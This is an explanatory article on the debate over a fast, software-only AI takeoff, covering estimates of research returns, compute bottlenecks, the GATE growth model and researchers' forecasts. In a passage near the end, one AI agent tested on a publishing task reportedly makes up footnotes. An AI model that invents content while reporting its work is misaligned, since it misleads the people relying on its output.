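# Epoch AI researchers' case against a fast, software-only AI takeoff

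## The proposed feedback loop and the researchers who doubt it

A software-only takeoff is a hypothetical rapid acceleration of AI progress in which AI systems improve AI software while the stock of computer chips stays roughly fixed. Writers also call it a "software-only singularity" or a "software intelligence explosion". Software here means everything in an AI system except the hardware, including the neural network's design, the training method and the training data.

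The idea of a fast, software-only takeoff rests on a feedback loop. If AI systems could do all the work of AI researchers, they could improve AI software. Better software would let the same chips run more of these artificial researchers, or more capable ones, which would then improve the software again. The loop needs no new chip factories or power stations, so its proponents think it could transform AI within months.

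Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett, who all worked at the research institute Epoch AI, doubt that a fast, software-only takeoff will happen. They still expect AI to match people eventually at nearly all work, and they think explosive economic growth could follow. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, called a broad "economic singularity" quite plausible. He argues that AI will first take over ordinary work across the economy, and that the resulting growth will pay for the chips and data that further AI progress needs. He rejects the idea that simulated researchers in one data centre could sustain rapid progress by themselves. He defined the disputed takeoff in testable terms, as a tenfold speed-up in algorithmic progress that lasts at least a few consecutive months while the stock of compute (computing power) no more than doubles. He put the chance of this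 within a decade at about 10%.

"Takeoff speed" is how fast AI improves once AI does the research, and "timelines" are about when that stage begins. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario AI 2027, forecast the two separately. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes that a "superhuman coder" exists in March 2027. This is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company does, only much faster and more cheaply. The median forecast from there is about one year to superintelligence, with no increase in the compute used for training. A reader could accept that forecast and still expect the superhuman coder to arrive decades later than 2027.

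In practice the two questions affect each other. Erdil thinks the popular case for automating all remote work in much less than ten years depends on a sudden speed-up from automated research. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, Besiroglu was asked how likely a software-only singularity would be if human-level AI did arrive in 2027. He answered "Quite high", because compute would have had little time to grow and software would have to account for the progress.

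### The people on each side

In 2022, Besiroglu co-founded Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI. He had met Erdil on a chat server for the forecasting site Metaculus, when Besiroglu was a graduate student doing economics research at Cambridge and Erdil was studying computer science in Ankara. Epoch later hired Erdil, and Barnett, a computer science graduate of Berkeley, joined them as a researcher. In a recorded conversation at Epoch, Erdil and Barnett found that their estimates of the time until a large rise in economic growth differed by roughly a factor of three.

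On 17 April 2025 Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced Mechanize, a company whose stated goal is to fully automate the economy. According to Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, Barnett had already left Epoch and the other two planned to stay about another month. Mechanize builds simulated work settings and sells them to AI laboratories for training models. In August 2026 SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed a report that Google was in talks to license some of the company's technology and hire some of its staff.

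The founders therefore have a commercial interest in the view that AI's value lies in ordinary work. However, their main estimates of the feedback loop predate the company, and the company now focuses on software engineering, a skill the loop would also need.

Besides *AI 2027*, the main case for the feedback loop is Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought in 2025. Davidson and Eth use the same kind of economic model as the Epoch researchers and take much of their evidence from Epoch's own estimates. The two groups disagree mainly about how to interpret those estimates and what the model leaves out.

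### When the loop accelerates and when it fizzles

Davidson and Eth explain the loop with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, and the requirement keeps growing by half each time, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into eight months. The dividing line between the two cases is a requirement that exactly doubles each time, which makes every doubling take two months.

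The formal version comes from growth economics. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

A is efficiency, here meaning the amount of research a given quantity of compute can produce. The left-hand side is its proportional growth rate. E is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much applying more effort at the same time helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as efficiency rises, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

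Erdil and his colleagues applied the equation to automated research in a companion article, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* Once AI does all the research, effort equals the stock of compute, c, multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it, so E = cA. Putting this into the equation gives a growth rate of θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β). With c fixed, progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the ratio r = λ/β, the "returns to research", exceeds 1. Every gain in efficiency then raises the growth rate, and A goes to infinity in a finite time. If r is below 1, growth continues but keeps slowing.

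The arithmetic is simplest when λ = 1. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, where r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. At r = 0.83, that factor is about 1.15, so each doubling takes 15% longer. If the first takes 12 months, the tenth takes about 43. At r = 1.4, the factor is about 0.82, so each doubling takes 18% less time. With the same 12-month start, the tenth takes about two months, and infinitely many doublings would take about 67 months in total. No real system would reach infinite efficiency, and Davidson and Eth expect physical limits to slow progress eventually, though they do not know how far above the first automated researchers those limits lie.

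Takeoff could be fast even if r is below 1. In one of Forethought's illustrations, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. Progress in that year depends heavily on how much research speeds up when a very large artificial workforce takes over from human researchers, which r does not measure. Davidson and Eth guess that this initial jump could cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two. An estimate of r just under 1 therefore supports the sceptics less than it first appears to.

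### What the 2024 estimates found

To measure r, researchers need data over time on both progress and the effort behind it. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho assembled such data for five kinds of software and reanalysed data on the whole US economy that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published in 2020.

| Field | Data on progress | Data on effort | Estimate of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish chess engine | 255 measurements of playing strength | Daily number of tests of proposed changes | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
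| Computer vision | One rate: efficiency doubled every 9 months, 2012–2022 | Number of publishing authors | 1.44 (90% interval 0.82–2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning | One rate: every 11 months, 2015–2019 | Number of publishing authors | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) |
| SAT solvers | One rate: every 2 years, 1997–2018 | Number of publishing authors | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) |
| Linear programming | One rate: every 6.3 years, 1998–2018 | Number of publishing authors | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) |
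| Whole US economy | Yearly productivity, 1948–2014 | Estimated number of researchers | About 0.25 to 0.32 |

Reinforcement learning trains an AI by trial and reward. SAT solvers are programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true. Linear programming finds the best plan under linear constraints. The figures for these fields and for computer vision are medians.

Erdil and his colleagues trusted the Stockfish estimate most because it had by far the best data. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers record how much playing strength each update adds. The researchers converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. They had enough observations to estimate the two exponents separately, at 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β. They also found that effort did matter (p = 0.004). With those exponents, each doubling in a self-running loop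 would take only about 6% longer than the last, so the example with λ = 1 exaggerates the slowdown. The estimate of 0.83 is also little more than one standard error below 1. They called the result "weak evidence" against an explosive loop, and only if AI research resembles work on chess engines.

The other four software estimates rest on much less evidence. For each field, the authors started from a very wide range of possible values for r, with a 90% interval from about 0.03 to 37, and updated it on a single average growth rate, which is too little data to test whether the equation fits the field. The resulting medians are also fairly close to what you get by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. For computer vision, this division gives 1.45 and the full method gives 1.44. For Stockfish, the division gives 2.4, almost three times the careful estimate. It is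 not always so far off (it gives 0.27 for the US economy), but one growth rate is not enough to tell how far off it is for computer vision.

SAT solvers have the highest of the four estimates, and the only one whose 90% interval lies entirely above 1. But Erdil and his colleagues inferred the growth rate for SAT solvers by combining the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with a judgment in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

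Another problem is that the loop depends on how much compute it takes to run a trained AI researcher, which neither set of data measures. The computer vision data measure the compute needed to train a system, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much experience a system needs to learn.

The figure for the US economy is far lower. Bloom and colleagues estimated 0.32, and the 2024 reanalysis gave about 0.25. At r = 0.25, again with λ = 1, each doubling of total factor productivity (the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain) would take eight times as long as the one before. But productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together that Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that the measured research effort had no effect. The contrast suggests that software offers better returns than research in general, but the evidence is too weak to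 show by how much.

Davidson and Eth weigh the same estimates differently. They give computer vision more weight than chess because it is closer to the AI systems that might one day do research, and they report that a preliminary internal analysis at Epoch put r at least as high for language models. They add that efficiency figures leave out new capabilities, which they think have mattered more than efficiency gains in old ones. Their point about relevance is reasonable, since a chess engine is a narrow program whose developers face different problems from those at an AI laboratory. But the most relevant field has only one data point, and the good data are from chess. Besiroglu said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the estimates were "a bit ambiguous" about whether research effort alone would produce acceleration or merely exponential growth.

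The researchers warned more about their model than about their data. The model's only input is research effort, but real AI research also uses compute for experiments, and better software elsewhere may not make those experiments much cheaper. If so, they wrote, the simple model overstates the case for a software-only takeoff. They noted that hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because new hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas. In that case, an estimate that counts only people would credit them with progress that depended on growing compute. The Stockfish figure has this problem too. It measures effort by the number of tests, and every test uses computing time, so it can't be used to estimate what the developers would have achieved with more ideas and no more testing.

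Epoch AI acknowledged that the model is conservative in holding the stock of compute constant, since companies would probably keep adding chips. More chips would make fast AI progress more likely overall, but they would not support the claim that software alone could produce it. That claim depends on how far a larger artificial workforce could make up for a fixed supply of experiments.

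## Whether a shortage of computing power would stop the loop

Erdil and Barnett made the central objection to a software-only takeoff in 2025, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

- AI research needs experiments as well as thought, and experiments use compute.
- Thought and experiments are complements, so a great deal more of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other.
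- In a software-only takeoff, the research workforce grows enormously while the compute for experiments stays fixed.
- Progress therefore comes to depend on the scarce experiments, and the loop fizzles until someone builds more chips.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI researchers need experiments. People disagree about how strongly research labor and computing power complement each other, and whether a fixed stock of chips limits researchers to a fixed number of experiments.

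As evidence that research effort and compute are complements, Erdil and Barnett noted that, among the software fields they had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each growing about three- to fourfold a year. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Besiroglu added that AI software progress sped up when growth in AI compute did, and that new algorithms tend to come from the laboratories with the most chips. Several of the most important algorithms, including the transformer (the design behind today's language models), made better use of hardware.

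These are correlations, and money could explain many of them, since a field that attracts investment hires more researchers and buys more chips at the same time. Erdil and Barnett accepted that the matching growth rates could not show how complementary the inputs are. They knew of no good estimate for AI research, so they used one from US manufacturing, where the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval had put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. This elasticity, written σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. When it is below 1, the scarce input limits output. Erdil and Barnett admitted that their evidence was of low quality and that σ for AI research might be 1 or more.

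### How low the ceiling would be

Tom Davidson turned the objection into arithmetic in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using a standard formula from economics:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour, all measured relative to today. The weight α sets how much compute matters at the start, and Davidson weights the two inputs equally, so α = 0.5. The parameter ρ is another way of writing the elasticity σ (ρ = 1 − 1/σ), and it is negative when the inputs are complements. An elasticity of 0.7 gives a ρ of about −0.43, which Davidson rounds to −0.4.

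If compute stays at K = 1 and research labour grows tenfold, then with ρ = −0.4, L^ρ falls from 1 to about 0.40. The average of 1 and 0.40 is 0.70, and raising that to the power 1/ρ, or −2.5, gives a speed of progress just under 2.5 times today's. A thousand times the labour gives 4.9 times the speed. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero and the speed approaches 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7 times today's, which no number of artificial researchers could exceed.

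The result is very sensitive to ρ:

| ρ | σ | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |

Davidson had heard that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling somewhere between about 2 and 100.

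Software efficiency can improve a great deal in total even if there is a limit on how fast it improves. If it normally triples every year, a year at 5.7 times the normal pace would multiply it by about 500. But Erdil and Barnett wrote that an elasticity of 0.7 would make a software-only takeoff fizzle out "after less than an order of magnitude of improvement in efficiency", meaning a total gain of less than tenfold. They showed no calculation, and Davidson could not work out where the figure came from.

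You can get a figure of about that size if "fizzle" means that progress stops accelerating. In the simple model of the loop, progress accelerates if the returns to research, r, exceed 1. With compute as a second input, r times labour's share must exceed 1, where labour's share is the percentage gain in speed from 1% more labour. At ρ = −0.4, this share starts at 0.5 and drops to about 0.28 once the workforce has grown tenfold. Progress would still be accelerating then only if r were above about 3.5, and the 2024 estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning were 1.44 and 1.58. With returns like those, progress would not accelerate even at the start. This version of the claim is weaker than it sounds, however, because research could still run several times faster than today for a while.

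### Are factories a good guide to AI research?

Davidson mostly disputes applying estimates from manufacturing to AI. In the data behind those estimates, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by a factor of about two. A takeoff would change it by several orders of magnitude, far beyond the range in which anyone has tested the formula. Estimates over longer periods also tend to show weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around whichever input has become plentiful. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

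Factory data also cover only what happens when a firm hires more workers, not what happens when workers become smarter or think faster. Davidson cites a survey in which Lifland and Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers what would happen if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was that progress would be six times as fast, a larger speedup than ρ = −0.4 allows even with an unlimited workforce. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and Besiroglu thinks AI researchers often overstate how much of their progress comes from clever ideas.

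Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, brought up another of Kokotajlo's surveys. Researchers who imagined having a thirtieth of their compute reportedly thought they would still make about a third of their usual progress. The formula with ρ = −0.4 and equal weights would predict about a tenth. Erdil replied that a single researcher who loses compute still benefits from the discoveries of everyone who kept theirs. Assessing a takeoff requires knowing how much progress the whole industry would have made with a thirtieth of its compute, and nobody has run that experiment.

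Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 hard to believe. He reached this view by considering what abundant researchers could do with fixed compute, such as running smaller experiments, stopping bad ones early and optimising every part of the system. He also argues that AI research needs only one workable route around the shortage, so it would adopt the methods that depend least on compute. He concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, and that compute would therefore not hold up the early stages of a takeoff. The table supports this for the first tenfold increase in labour, where those two values of ρ give 2.8 and 3.2. For a thousandfold increase they give 10 and 32, a difference that is harder to ignore. Davidson concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

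His best reply, I think most readers will find, concerns the supply of experiments.

The number of experiments may grow even if the number of chips stays fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can train twice as many models of a given capability on the same chips. Experiments and research labour then grow together, and in the formula, doubling both inputs doubles the speed whatever the value of ρ. This removes the ceiling, so the outcome again depends on whether r is above 1. When Patel put this argument to Besiroglu, Besiroglu called the logic "fine" and relied instead on diminishing returns and the historical importance of hardware.

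Davidson himself states a better answer for the sceptics. Perhaps the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest training runs, such as those that use 1% of a laboratory's compute. A laboratory can run at most a hundred of those at a time, however good its software.

Davidson doubts that researchers need near-frontier experiments, because they may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller ones. He adds that if they did need them, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI compute and the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. Progress did not slow, which is a serious problem for the strict version of the objection. However, his comparison uses the world's compute, and the leading laboratories may have increased their share of it enough to keep their own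 number of large experiments steady.

### Estimates from AI laboratories

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ for AI research directly. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, compute and the rental price of chips. Their method assumes that firms choose the cheapest mix of inputs. If compute becomes cheaper relative to wages and firms respond by using far more compute per employee, compute and staff must be easy to substitute for each other.

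In the raw figures, compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and compute per employee rose even faster, so the estimated elasticity, σ, is 2.58 (standard error 0.34). With an elasticity that high, a shortage of compute would not stop the loop, and a takeoff would again require only that r exceed 1.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a firm could afford. Chips had become cheaper, but frontier models had grown so much that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Firms nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on compute, as expected if they could not do without the experiments. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without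 extra experiments. In that case, the loop could explode only if advances in software made further improvements so much easier to find that human researchers alone could set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every firm and year. This effectively holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The ratio is also in doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. Using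 the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had been stable, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

The higher estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It drops to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. The second figure is just below the dividing line of 1, but its standard error is 0.10, so the true value could easily be on either side.

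Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill concluded in November 2025 that the debate needed experiments more than further statistics. Their central estimates of r for three areas of AI research were between 1.2 and 1.9. These estimates favour a takeoff, but they assume that research needs only automated researchers. If compute makes up about two thirds of the research input, as Ho and Whitfill guessed, and σ is exactly 1, the effective returns are only a third as large, about 0.4 to 0.6. A shortage of compute could therefore stop the loop from accelerating even though the formula has no ceiling in that case.

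They acknowledged the limits of the data. Counts of published papers miss ideas from neighbouring fields, figures for company staff and compute miss academic work, and progress is known only as an average rate. They proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group discovers, and testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. However, tests at the frontier require frontier-scale compute. Besiroglu has said that some laboratories already give different teams different resources, but the laboratories have not published the results.

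The question was still open in September 2026. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) called the evidence on compute "mixed". The paper's 22 authors include Davidson and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They accept that the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. They say it is unclear whether experiments must grow this way, because researchers may learn little about large models from small experiments but already make some useful extrapolations from very small ones.

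### Innovations that pay off only at scale

Even if experiments needed little compute, a laboratory with fixed compute could discover some innovations and still gain little from them, because they help only when the final training run is large. Erdil wrote in April 2025 that most important software innovations seem to work only at large compute scales.

Later that year, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the idea in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older type of neural network. At a training scale of 10^15 operations, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same performance. At 3 × 10^16 operations it needed 26 times less, and extrapolating to 10^23 gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. Most of that gain came from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and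 training data. The gains that people had attributed to a steady stream of discoveries may therefore have come largely from using a few discoveries at ever larger scale.

Ho discussed this result in an essay for Epoch AI in February 2026. He thinks it exposes a flaw in existing models of a takeoff, which attribute progress that needed larger training runs to research effort. He also cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale.

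Ho saw reasons to hesitate, however. The experiments used at most 10^18 operations, so the headline figure rests on an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. They also left out improvements made after the main stage of training and did not test the effect of better data, which may be the larger source of progress and might not need more compute. Capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thought data was a better explanation for this than scale. He had also raised his estimate of overall software progress from about threefold to about tenfold a year, which makes the returns to research look several times higher.

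Automated researchers might find innovations that bring large gains at today's scale. Ho suspects these are hard to find, because people would probably have found them already if they were easy, but he cannot rule out that a huge and very capable workforce would succeed. On balance, he came to think a takeoff was less likely than he had previously thought, but he doubts that the bottlenecks are strong enough to rule it out.

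### How likely they think it is

Erdil, Davidson and Ho have all put numbers on a software-only takeoff, but for different events:

| Forecaster | Date | Probability | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | April 2025 | About 10% | Within a decade, algorithmic progress speeds up tenfold for at least a few months while compute no more than doubles |
| Davidson | April 2025 | 10–40% | Effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year with no new hardware |
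| Ho | February 2026 | About 15% | Once AI automates AI research, software improves about 100,000-fold in a year |

Erdil's event needs much less total progress than the others. If software normally improves tenfold a year, three months at ten times that pace would improve it about 300-fold. A 100,000-fold gain in a year would take only five times the normal pace, but for the whole year. If software normally improves threefold a year, the same gain would take slightly more than ten times the normal pace.

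The different conditions behind the estimates matter at least as much. Ho assumes that AI has already automated AI research, while Erdil's 10% also accounts for the chance that this does not happen within the decade. Erdil thought there was only about a 30% chance that AI would automate all remote work in that time, and he does not expect AI research to be much easier to automate. If research automation is about equally likely, his 10% implies roughly a one in three chance of a takeoff once it arrives. He also described his arguments as "not very strong" and thought a takeoff about as likely as not if they fail. He and Davidson therefore disagree less than their reputations suggest.

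In July 2026, Ho and his colleague JS Denain wrote in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* that it was "actually quite plausible" that AI systems would get "wildly better very quickly" once AI had automated all of AI research, or at least that the bottlenecks did not clearly prevent this. They did not specify how fast or require the stock of chips to stay fixed, so their view is compatible with Ho's 15%. They had doubts about the next step, from much better AI to new technologies in the physical world.

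## Whether AI's value comes from research or from automating work in general

Erdil and Barnett expect most of AI's economic value to come from automating ordinary jobs, even if automated research makes AI much better within a year. They wrote their 2025 essay for Epoch AI in reply to the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who had all singled out faster science as a main benefit of AI. Erdil and Barnett argue that research adds less to growth than people assume, and that by the time AI can do a researcher's whole job, it will be able to do most other jobs too.

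Erdil and Barnett agree that an AI used only for research would be very valuable and would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth. They think using the same AI for everything else would add more.

### How much research adds to growth

From 1988 to 2022, US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 percentage points of this to private research. Erdil and Barnett attribute about another 0.2 points to public research, based on a 2023 estimate by Fieldhouse and Mertens. Together, private and public research explain about a fifth of the growth. Around half of the growth came from giving each worker more capital, such as machines and buildings. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing know-how explain much of the rest.

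US firms and households put about $5 trillion a year into capital and $1 trillion into private research, roughly in proportion to what each contributes to growth. The country also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour.

Erdil and Barnett then compare how strongly output responds to labour and to research. The elasticity of output with respect to labour is about 0.6, so doubling all labour would raise output by about 52%. They put the elasticity for research at about a fifth of that, or 0.12, so doubling research would raise output by about 9%. Even if research caused all growth in total factor productivity, which they consider an unsupported assumption, its elasticity would be about 0.3, and doubling it would raise output by 23%.

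These comparisons assume that labour and research grow by the same percentage. But early AI workers will be limited in number, and a given number of workers expands a small workforce by a larger percentage than a big one. Suppose AI supplied labour worth as much as today's research payroll. Used in research, it would double the research workforce and eventually raise output by about 9%, assuming the lower elasticity. Spread over ordinary jobs, it would add 5% to the workforce and raise output by about 3%. Ordinary work would raise output more only once AI labour was worth about 15 times the research payroll, or 360 times if the elasticity is 0.3.

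This calculation overstates the value of research, because research also needs equipment and its benefits take longer to arrive. Still, it suggests that the growth accounting best supports Erdil and Barnett when AI labour is already abundant. Their stronger argument for the earlier period is that a company can often earn more by selling AI for ordinary work than by doing research, because most of the benefit of research goes to people other than the company that paid for it. An AI laboratory is a partial exception, since it can keep a better training method secret and sell the resulting model.

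Research's past share of growth is also a poor guide to a world with unlimited researchers. People take decades to train, so research effort has never been able to grow a thousandfold in a few years. A country could also gain a decisive military advantage from automated weapons research that added almost nothing to measured output. AI research is a tiny part of the economy, so its contribution to growth is very weak evidence of how fast it could improve AI.

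The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, whom Epoch AI quoted in July 2026, expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to invent technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. If she is right, the historical accounts will be of little use in predicting what happens next.

### Whether a researcher's job is harder to automate

Erdil and Barnett argue that doing research takes more than coding, mathematics and data analysis, the tasks reasoning models do best. They took 14 tasks of medical scientists from O*NET, a US database of occupations, and assessed whether each needed only abstract reasoning, meaning purely linguistic, logical or mathematical skill. By their judgment six did, including writing articles and grant applications. The other eight included handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies.

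Weighting all 14 tasks by their importance scores barely changes the result (40% instead of 43%), even though only one of the five most important tasks is on the list of six.

They also had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations by whether they needed abstract reasoning, complex computer use or physical presence. Much of the work fell outside abstract reasoning. But all the labels, whether assigned by the authors or by a language model, are guesses, and some are debatable. For example, the authors counted teaching physicians laboratory procedures as abstract reasoning.

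A bigger problem is that the Epoch AI researchers labelled only research jobs. To show that ordinary jobs will be automated first, they would also have needed to label the jobs of the shop workers, estate agents and IT staff they mention, and many of those jobs also require people to be physically present or to coordinate with others. Medical science is also a poor proxy for AI research, which takes place almost entirely on computers.

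AI research might be automated early for several reasons. Its workers are highly paid, so replacing them saves money even if the AI is expensive to run. A brilliant but unreliable AI can still be useful, because a lab can test many ideas and keep the few that work. The work is lightly regulated, and the companies building the AI know it better than any other job.

Erdil and Barnett's historical evidence is more persuasive. By 2025, software libraries, coding assistants and laboratory machines had already automated large parts of research, but science had not accelerated dramatically. Researchers spent more of their time on the tasks that remained. This fits the idea that the unautomated part of a job limits how fast the whole job gets done, although the coding assistants of that time were much weaker than today's.

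### The predicted order against the evidence from 2026

Erdil and Barnett predicted that AI would automate a large share of the general workforce before it could fully take over research. AI's rapid progress in mathematics and coding during 2026 does not refute this, because they had listed both among the tasks best suited to reasoning models. The prediction would be wrong if AI took over whole research jobs while people still did most office work.

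Evidence on ordinary work also shows that AI can do well on a job's tasks without automating the job. OpenAI's benchmark GDPval tests AI on realistic tasks from a wide range of US occupations. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval soon after the benchmark's release, yet AI's economic effects were still muted in February 2026.

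The Epoch researcher who wrote that essay gave AI agents three tasks from the job:

- **Coding:** Anthropic's Claude Code rebuilt the website of an economic model. The site worked, but many of its predictions were far from the original's.
- **Writing:** Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article. After about forty comments, it still had so many small errors that the researcher would rather have started again.
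- **Publishing:** Two agents tried to copy a finished article into an online publishing tool. One resorted to reading the text screenshot by screenshot, and the other made up the footnotes.

Models have improved since then, so the failures matter less than the pattern. The researcher thought AI had an even chance of completing the coding task by late 2027, but expected the same odds for the publishing chore, which takes a person about two hours, only by mid-2028. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, had found that this length was 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than its headline figure. Both were doubling about twice a year, which puts computer use roughly three years behind.

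That lag is a problem for the predicted order, because much office work involves clicking through programs, while AI research relies more on code. If the lag persists, AI could take over much of AI research before it can do many routine office jobs.

The same essay also supports part of the sceptics' case. Once AI does one task well, people move to the tasks it cannot do, so a job can survive after AI takes over many of its tasks. The researcher expected this to continue for several years after AI had learned to do large parts of the work. For the same reason, AI research could remain a human job for longer than benchmarks of AI research suggest.

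### How the GATE model works

Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett also helped build a model of broad automation, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, described in *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu et al., 2025). In the model, an imaginary planner who knows how automation will unfold divides the world's output each year between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on hardware and software. The planner tries to maximise people's lifetime wellbeing from consumption.

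The first step turns money into compute. Effective compute, C, is the stock of physical compute, Q, multiplied by software efficiency, S:

C = Q · S

By default, 30% of the chip stock wears out each year. Adding compute equal to half the existing stock in one year costs 3.75 times the normal price, and adding as much as already exists costs ten times the normal price. These adjustment costs represent the difficulty of building chip factories and their supply chains quickly.

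The planner then splits effective compute between training better AI and running it. The share of tasks AI can do, f, starts at 10% and rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

f = 0.1 + 0.9 · (log C_T − log C_0) / (log C_1 − log C_0)

Here C_T is the compute used in the largest training run, adjusted for the benefit of letting AI think longer when it runs. C_0 is the compute at which further automation begins, about 10^30.5 operations by default. C_1 is the compute at which AI can do every task, 10^36.5 operations, based on Cotra's 2020 comparison with the human brain and evolution. Between C_0 and C_1, each tenfold increase in compute automates about another 15% of tasks. The authors consider anything from 10^33 to 10^41 plausible for C_1.

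AI workers join human workers on the automated tasks, and labour combines with ordinary capital, K, to produce output, Y:

Y = A · L^0.65 · K^0.35, with L = [∫ L_i^ρ di]^(1/ρ)

L_i is the labour on task i, and A is total factor productivity, which stays constant. ρ plays the same role as in Davidson's formula, but for substitution between tasks. Its default of −0.65 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, so tasks that only people can do limit the gains from automating the rest.

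Partial automation can have a large effect. Suppose AI supplied unlimited labour for 30% of tasks and every worker moved to the other 70%. The effective labour force would be about 2.5 times as large as without automation, and output would rise by about 80% even without more capital. If nobody could change tasks, the effective labour force would grow by a factor of only 1.7. The default setting lets everyone move freely. Higher output then pays for more chips and research, and the cycle repeats.

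### What GATE predicts

Epoch AI's launch announcement, *GATE* (2025), reports that the model's default settings produce 23% growth in world output in 2027, compared with a recent average of about 3% a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, called the 23% figure extremely unlikely to be correct. In their simulations, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year when it has automated between 50% and 70%.

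They also tried less favourable settings. They made research less productive, had investors assume a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks, and stopped workers from changing tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year at 40% automation and became explosive around full automation.

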